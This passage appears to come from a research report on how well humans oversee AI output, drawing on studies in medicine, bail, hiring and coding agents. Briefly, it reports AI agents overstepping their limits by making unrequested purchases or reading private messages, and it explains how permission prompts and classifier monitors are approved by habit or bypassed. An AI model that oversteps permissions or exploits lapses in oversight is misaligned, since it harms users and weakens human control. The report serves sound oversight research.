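This reviewer overrides 218 outputs, or 2.18%. A reviewer who overrode 2.18% of outputs at random would have the same approval rate. The table compares both with a third reviewer, who is as skilled as the first but more willing to override outputs.

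| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound outputs overturned | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 97.8% | 120 | 80 | 98 | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Random | 97.8% | 4 | 196 | 214 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Skilled, readier to object | 94.8% | 157 | 43 | 360 | 2.58 | 0.50 |

The random reviewer catches about 4 errors instead of 120, but the approval rate doesn't show this. The Swiss refugee trial had the same problem, because officers approved optimised and random recommendations about equally often.

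The third reviewer catches 37 more errors than the first but overturns 262 more sound outputs. This is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output. That might well be true in a cancer clinic, but probably not in an office that sorts routine letters.

The two measures also suggest different remedies. If $d'$ is low, reviewers need better information, more time or more expertise. If $d'$ is good but $c$ is too high, reviewers may already notice many of the errors they let through, and the organisation should ask what stops them from objecting. If $H$ and $F$ include cases that never reached the reviewer, $d'$ describes the whole oversight arrangement. To assess the reviewer alone, an evaluator should count only the cases that person saw.

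Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. A reviewer who catches all 20 has an infinite $d'$, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating it. The formulas also assume that both groups have the same spread, which analysts can't check from one pair of rates.

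The same arithmetic applies to Article 14's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If each catches 60% of false matches independently, and one objection is enough to stop the process, together they catch $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$. They also block more correct matches, about 2% instead of 1%. But if both miss the same false matches, perhaps because both trust the same confidence score, the catch rate stays at 60%. DIN's contents list for the draft standard includes mechanisms to keep these reviewers independent. An evaluator can check whether the mechanisms work by comparing how often both reviewers miss the same error with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

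### When are two better than one?

Synergy appears hard to achieve. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

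How well oversight appears to work depends heavily on the comparison. In the SNAP experiment, the best suggestions made caseworkers far more accurate, but copying every suggestion would have been even more accurate. A vendor could report only the first result.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates the difficulty of oversight with a hypothetical system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the doctors used their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the system, they would be right 80% of the time, the same as without it. They can do better than 90% only if they can tell when to overrule the system.

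A formula shows how accurate a reviewer needs to be. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy and $r$ the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. If every overturned sound output becomes a wrong one, their joint accuracy is

$$A = a(1 - F) + (1 - a)\,H r$$

This is higher than the system's own accuracy only when

$$F < \frac{(1 - a)\,H r}{a}$$

The skilled reviewer in the earlier example barely meets this condition. When the system is 98% accurate and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the false alarm rate has to stay below 1.22%, even if the reviewer corrects every caught error properly. At a false alarm rate of 1%, review then raises the number of correct outputs from 9,800 to 9,822 out of 10,000. If the reviewer gets only four out of five corrections right, the number falls to 9,798, slightly fewer than the system gets right alone.

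The more accurate a system is, the fewer false alarms a reviewer can raise before lowering its accuracy. If only 20 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 12 errors and overturn about 100 correct outputs. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.12% for the review not to lower accuracy. Some research that In-Mind cites suggests that people also find errors harder to recognise as AI improves. The older experiments may therefore overstate how much people would add to today's systems on tasks where AI is already stronger.

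Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so a reviewer who lowers it may still make the system safer. Catching 12 fatal drug interactions could easily justify 100 unnecessary phone calls to a pharmacist. Evaluators should therefore separately report the number and severity of the errors that reviewers caught, missed and introduced.

Another way to improve the balance is to send people only the cases in which they are likely to help. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate an AI agent and its reviewers as a single system, testing 16 agents on 750 clinical audit cases. In one kind of case, the agent reads a patient's records and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each case, the agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and an oversight policy determines which verdicts go to a clinician.

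In the evaluation, researchers first run the agent and score its work. They then use some of the cases to find the cheapest policy that reaches a target accuracy. Finally, they freeze that policy and test it on cases they haven't used, so that it can't pass just because it suits the cases used to choose it.

Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

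The exact percentages are less useful for planning. A flawless clinician who reviewed GPT-5.4's cases at random would have to see only about 12% of them to raise its accuracy to 76%. The much higher figure probably reflects assumptions about reviewers' mistakes, the margin needed to pass the final test, or confidence scores that were a poor guide to errors. Chatrath and colleagues can test such policies by replaying saved agent runs instead of putting each policy into practice, so the result depends on how well their model of the reviewers matches real ones. Clinicians who receive only doubtful cases might become more alert or tire sooner. Before relying on such a policy, a deployer would need to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms.

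### What if there is no agreed right answer?

All these measures require ground truth, which may not exist when the possible error is unfairness. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

For example, suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 50 would. A system that predicts this perfectly approves 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. If fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, the system's decisions need no correction. If fairness means equal approval rates, an overseer could approve 65 people in each group by refusing 15 in group A who would repay and accepting 15 in group B who would not. Those 30 overrides all count as catches if the evaluation defines fairness as equal approval rates, but as false alarms if it defines fairness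 as lending to everyone who would repay.

The organisation therefore has to choose a definition before the test and explain who chose it. The EDPS recommends involving the people whom a system affects in its design and use, and a good way to start is to involve them in this choice. Evaluators can also score the same decisions under two or three definitions. If an overseer scores well under all of them, the disagreement matters less. If the overseer scores well under only some, the organisation can see what it would give up by choosing one definition over another.

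Evaluators can sometimes test oversight without agreeing on the correct decision. For example, they can create two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, then have the system score one of them lower. The difference is unjustified whichever score is correct. But a reviewer who sees only one of the applications can't discover the problem, however attentive they are. A test of individual reviewers should therefore show them both, or use cases in which the unfairness is visible in a single file.

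Many forms of unfairness appear only in totals, for example when a system rejects one group more often over several months, so finding them requires systemic oversight. The evaluator would measure whether the responsible staff notice a known disparity in the data, how long they take, and whether anyone changes the system afterwards.

In other cases, a panel can provide a reference. Several qualified people judge each case separately, and the evaluator calculates the overseer's catch and false alarm rates only for cases on which they agree. The evaluator should report the share of cases without agreement next to those rates, since agreed cases are probably easier. This share can be large even in medicine. The doctors who rated Penda's notes agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. For disputed cases, an evaluator can still check whether the overseer had the relevant information,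 gave reasons and referred the case to someone else when the rules required it.

Researchers can also measure the effect of oversight without judging whether each decision was right. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some worked without AI recommendations, some received them from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. If the professionals had been correcting unfair advice, they should have followed the system without the feature less often than the one designed to reduce bias. The researchers found no such tendency, and participants generally put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training in spotting bias would probably do little to change the decisions of people who notice it but think their employer would prefer them to ignore it.

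## Do reviewers catch faulty output when they are tested?

Many airports run planted-error tests on their security officers during ordinary shifts. Software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag that an officer is checking. This technique, *threat image projection*, gives officers regular feedback on whether they catch threats, which they would otherwise rarely get because real threats are so uncommon. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few planted threats must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to screening.

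*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the fake threats edited into X-ray images, about as many as in earlier studies. Fifty-one officers then rated 600 of the edited images and found something unrealistic in 34% of them, such as a gun that seemed to pass through another object, or one lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. They found problems in 8% of the images with threats added to bags and 65% of those with threats added to loose items in a tray. Officers may catch some fake threats by noticing bad editing, which wouldn't help them find a real gun. Tests of AI output can have the same flaw if the planted errors are cruder than the ones the system makes.

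### Why people miss rare errors more often

Airports also plant threats so that screeners see them more often. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms, looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that an image was harmless. In signal detection terms, they had become more reluctant to report a target.

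This can be a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose an officer is fairly good at telling threats from harmless items (a $d'$ of 2.5) and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. When half the images contain a threat, the officer does best by using a threshold that catches 89% of threats and stops 11% of harmless bags. If only 20 images in 1,000 contain a threat, an officer using the same threshold would catch 18 threats but raise about 104 false alarms. An officer much more reluctant to stop bags would catch only 8 threats but raise about 2 false alarms, making far fewer mistakes in total. An airport wouldn't want this, because missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless bag. But officers see the consequences of false alarms every day and almost never see those of a miss.

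People who check AI output are in a similar position, and errors become rarer as the system improves. A test in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore greatly overstate the share of errors that the same reviewers would catch at work.

### Designing a test

An organisation that wanted to test how well caseworkers check a benefits chatbot could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the errors. The best source is the chatbot's own past mistakes. Experts should confirm that each answer is wrong and that a caseworker could have discovered this with the information available. The test should include both obvious and subtle errors, and report the results separately.
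2. Decide how often to plant them. The rate should be close to the chatbot's normal error rate. If that would take too long, evaluators can plant errors more often and use two different rates to see how much the frequency matters.
3. Keep the details secret. Caseworkers should know that tests take place and agree to them, but not know when they happen or what the errors look like.
4. Prevent harm. If a caseworker approves a planted error, the software has to supply the right answer before the client hears the wrong one.
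5. Score both kinds of mistake. Evaluators need the false alarm rate on comparable sound answers as well as the catch rate. They should also ask for reasons, since a caseworker may reject a wrong answer because of something that was actually correct.
6. Debrief the caseworkers promptly. Someone who believed a planted answer might repeat it to the next client. If managers use the results to punish people, caseworkers may start rejecting everything or warning each other about tests.

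### One dangerous command in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of whether people catch a dangerous command in the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

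Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Readers can reconstruct the full results from the published totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
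| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%), and auto mode caught 89.0% (86.9% to 90.7%). Chance can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, though the interval for auto mode may be too narrow. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, auto mode's result is based on much less evidence than the total number of commands shown suggests.

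The testers would also have added little as a second check on auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, and so could rarity, since testers who have seen 50 harmless prompts in a row have reason to expect another. Some of the drop may also reflect differences between testers. Those who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the position of the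 dangerous prompt at random.

The most important missing number is the false alarm rate. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

### Permission prompts in real projects

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An approval rate means little by itself, but together with the test, it suggests that many people approve prompts out of habit. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. A plan is probably easier to understand than a command and comes up less often, so people may give it more thought. They may also reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch faulty plans.

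Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see, which is consistent with the earlier finding about auto-approval and experience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Even an attentive user may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts explain less of the Claude Code result, since those commands were clearly dangerous as displayed.

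Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

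These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 7.2 per 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the opposite of what the published figures suggest. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did.

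The controlled test is stronger evidence, but 13.6% may not be the catch rate in ordinary work. The testers had none of their own projects at risk and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers protecting their own files might be more careful. But people who know they are taking part in an evaluation usually pay more attention. Anthropic was also defending a product decision, since it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans a week after publishing the results. The basic finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands even if they had caught three times as many.

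The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, fully agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but noted that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

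### Tests with more frequent or less visible faults

An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a much higher catch rate. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and wrongly refused about 6% of those the task required.

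Several differences from the Claude Code test could explain the higher figure. Faulty actions made up 39% of the prompts, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session ended after 18 decisions. The faults were also of a different kind. For example, 88% of the time, participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted each approval as a miss, although some participants may have been glad of the call.

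For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, so a shorter and more relevant list of prompts didn't improve the result. Auto mode could have the same problem, because Claude sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead after the classifier blocks an action. The 89% figure measures only what the classifier blocks, and users could undo some of that protection by approving the blocked actions.

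The remaining participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some of these participants after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with the other participants less reliable, but the comparison provides no evidence that people protect themselves better by writing their own rules.

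Reviewers also catch visible faults much more reliably than hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed but often missed the undetected defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A test that planted only visible failures would have overestimated how well these people catch faults.

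### Do professionals correct a biased recommendation?

Discrimination is harder to plant than other errors, because a biased system can still recommend a suitable person. The Joint Research Centre experiment mentioned earlier avoided this problem by comparing how professionals responded to a biased system and a fairer one. Two publications describe the experiment in detail: *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, and a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

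The researchers first had 528 people in Germany and Italy do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict how well each person would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals took the role of employer or lender. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

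The professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair models partly to choose applicants who matched their own preferences.

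Without AI, professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair models removed the bias against men, while the generic models increased discrimination against Italians. The two publications differ on how the generic models affected gender bias. The shorter paper reports that they led to discrimination against women. The longer report's detailed analysis finds that they reduced the overall bias against men, and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals. Both conclude that human review didn't prevent discrimination.

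The professionals' own judgement was no better than choosing at random. Lenders got back an average of 107 to 110 points on each 100-point loan, with or without AI, but would have got 115 to 120 by following the recommendations. The real advantage of following them may be smaller, because the researchers didn't hold back a separate group of applicants to test the models.

The payment scheme gave participants a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, since following the generic models would have earned them the most. They tended to put their company's interests first, which suggests that similar pressure exists at work. The 13 volunteers who gave follow-up interviews wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers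 data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment didn't test whether this would help.

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington hiring experiment, doing so 90% of the time according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. With little else to distinguish the candidates, people may have let the AI decide. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing.

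### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested whether doctors with AI training would notice wrong AI advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

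*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's advice was error-free and 73.3% when it contained errors in half the cases, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). If scores on the other half were unaffected, the fall on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

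The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, but 20 hours of training wasn't enough. It also can't show whether imperfect advice is worse than none, because all the doctors could see recommendations. Doctors might do worse in ordinary practice, because errors in half the cases should have been easier to notice than a good system's occasional mistakes.

### What raises catch rates?

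Professional experience helps, but it leaves many errors uncaught. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Practice at the specific checking task may also help. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that training made people better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

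General warnings have a mixed record. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't, but these self-reports don't show whether people caught the errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In the European experiment, the explicit warning about discrimination didn't make professionals any less likely to follow the biased models.

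Explanations can also make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. This fits the earlier finding that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem.

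Better permission prompts might help for the same reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing what an action would do and whether the user could reverse it. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool shouldn't treat 50 approvals as evidence that the user wants it to stop asking. A planted-error test could show whether these proposals help reviewers catch more errors.

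The most promising results come from telling reviewers which outputs need attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, failed checks pointed reviewers to defective code. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a similar cue for diagnoses in a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light, based on ratings by three other AI models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

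The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. Also, if all three models behind the light make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and might check it less carefully than if there were no light. A hospital that wants to use such a cue should include such cases in its planted-error test.

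## What do records of real decisions show about overrides?

Many organisations have records of thousands of real decisions in which a reviewer accepted or overrode a system's output. These records show what reviewers did under ordinary pressure and with real consequences, whereas people may behave differently in a test with planted errors. The records are harder to score than such a test, where the right answer is known in advance, because an evaluator has to work out afterwards whether the reviewer or the system was right.

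### Override rates, accuracy and time

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure to calculate. A 2% rate may mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewer has stopped reading the outputs, while a 90% rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the system raises useless warnings.

Evaluators can learn more by checking how often overrides and acceptances were right. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a test of this against a reference standard. The pharmacist was right to accept 61 of the 66 system warnings they accepted (92%) and right to override 10 of the 11 they overrode (91%).

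Overrides can be much less accurate than acceptances and still reduce errors. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with a system's advice, accepting 900 outputs and overriding 100. An audit finds that 96% of the acceptances and 70% of the overrides were right. The reviewer let through 36 errors and introduced 30, for a total of 66. Accepting every output would have led to 106 errors, the same 36 plus the 70 that the reviewer corrected. When there are only two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy as long as more than half of the overrides are right.

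The time spent on each case is also hard to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 119 German radiologists who could choose whether to use AI support for each examination. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for images the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for images with no tag and 99 seconds for images it considered highly suspicious. They may have sensibly saved their effort for difficult images or trusted the tag too much. Among women screened with AI support, 8,032 examinations tagged as normal still went to a consensus conference, and 20 of these women had cancer. However, two radiologists read every examination, and often only one could see the tag, so some of those referrals may have come from a radiologist who couldn't see it.

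Some reviews are too short for anyone to have read the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged a mismatch between the patient's diagnosis and the test or procedure, and the doctors signed off on the denials. Cigna said that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care.

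Many of the denials may have been correct, since software can easily check whether two codes match. But the doctors could hardly have caught the incorrect ones. The EDPS notes that some researchers call it "quasi-automation" when people formally make a decision but in practice follow the system. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when reviewers rely on it this heavily.

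Comparing reviewers can mislead too, because they may see different cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Emergency staff overrode 4% of their alerts and rheumatologists overrode 57%. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 4% of the rest. Rheumatologists may see more patients who have taken these drugs before, so retraining them because of the 57% rate could be a mistake.

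### Why do doctors override most alerts?

Medicine has the longest record of overrides, because hospital software has been warning doctors about risky prescriptions for decades. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about possible drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

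A common explanation for overrides is *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because so many alerts are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss even the alerts that could prevent harm. But a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an overridden alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to make an exception.

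To tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, researchers have pharmacists or doctors check a sample of overrides against patients' charts and the relevant guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which did this. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was 63.4% or more for drug allergies but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share judged inappropriate ranging from 3.2% to more than 90%. An override rate of 80% could therefore reflect very safe or very dangerous practice.

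Part of the spread comes from the scoring. Each study set its own criteria, so another team might have judged the same overrides differently, even though raters within a study usually agreed well (kappa of 0.79 to 0.97). Raters also often accepted "will monitor" as a good reason, although it only states what the clinician intends to do. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. An evaluator could check later records to see whether the clinicians measured the blood pressure again.

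Accepted alerts need the same scrutiny as overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently followed an alert then prescribed the same drug again. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. These cases would have appeared as successes in a log that stopped at the first click.

Few studies follow patients long enough to see whether an override hurt them. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, and only five assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, five of which looked for harm from drugs. All five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

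Newer warnings use AI to predict which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large American health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. They had some reason to ignore the alerts, because the model had partly learned to detect when doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alert then gives them little new information. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

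Another system, TREWS, had better results. Johns Hopkins developed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and a study at five hospitals used it to monitor 590,736 patients. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* lists the study among the non-randomised studies that reported effects on mortality. Staff decided which alerts to act on, so patients whose alerts they confirmed may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival.

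The German mammography study can count the cancers found after radiologists accepted a warning from the AI, but not those missed because they rejected one. The software asked radiologists to look again when they had judged an image unsuspicious and the AI strongly disagreed. It displayed this warning for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, and 204 of those women had cancer. They rejected the other 1,156, and those women had no further tests unless the second radiologist raised a concern.

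Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women without increasing the number recalled for tests. This is encouraging, but the comparison depends on statistical adjustment because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

### When a decision hides its own outcome

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. It is worst in decisions about bail, where a judge either releases or detains a defendant before trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states it in one line:

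$$Y = ZY^*$$

In the bail example, $Y^*$ is 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct when released, such as missing a court date or being arrested again. $Z$ is 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and $Y$ is the recorded outcome. If the judge detains the defendant, $Z$ and $Y$ are both 0, whatever the defendant would have done.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 1,000 defendants. Judges override it and release 540, of whom 108 (20%) commit misconduct. Nobody knows how the 460 detained defendants would have behaved if released. The misconduct rate for all 1,000 would be 10.8% if none of those 460 committed misconduct and 56.8% if all of them did. The evaluator can't assume that the detained defendants would also have had a 20% rate, because the judges probably detained the people who worried them most, perhaps for reasons that the record doesn't contain.

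Evaluators can partly solve the problem in three ways:

- **Audit a random sample.** This works when the right answer can still be found. An insurer could have independent doctors reread a few hundred denied claims in full. A screening programme could offer further tests to a random sample of women whose warnings a radiologist had rejected. If 300 of them had tests and none had cancer, the true rate would probably be below 1%.
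- **Wait for outcomes that someone else records.** For example, a cancer registry may show which women received a diagnosis before their next screening. But an intervention can change the outcome. If a social worker investigates a family and the child comes to no harm, the investigation may have been unnecessary, or it may have worked.
- **Use chance assignment.** If cases reach reviewers more or less at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix. Differences in their results then come from the reviewers rather than the cases, and lenient reviewers provide information about cases that strict ones would have refused.

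Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 95%, and that 12% and 14% of those released, respectively, commit misconduct. If the judges see similar defendants, a straight line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of about 14.7% if everyone were released. The lenient judge's record alone puts that rate between 13.3% and 18.3%, so the estimate doesn't require much extrapolation.

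### How well do judges depart from risk scores?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

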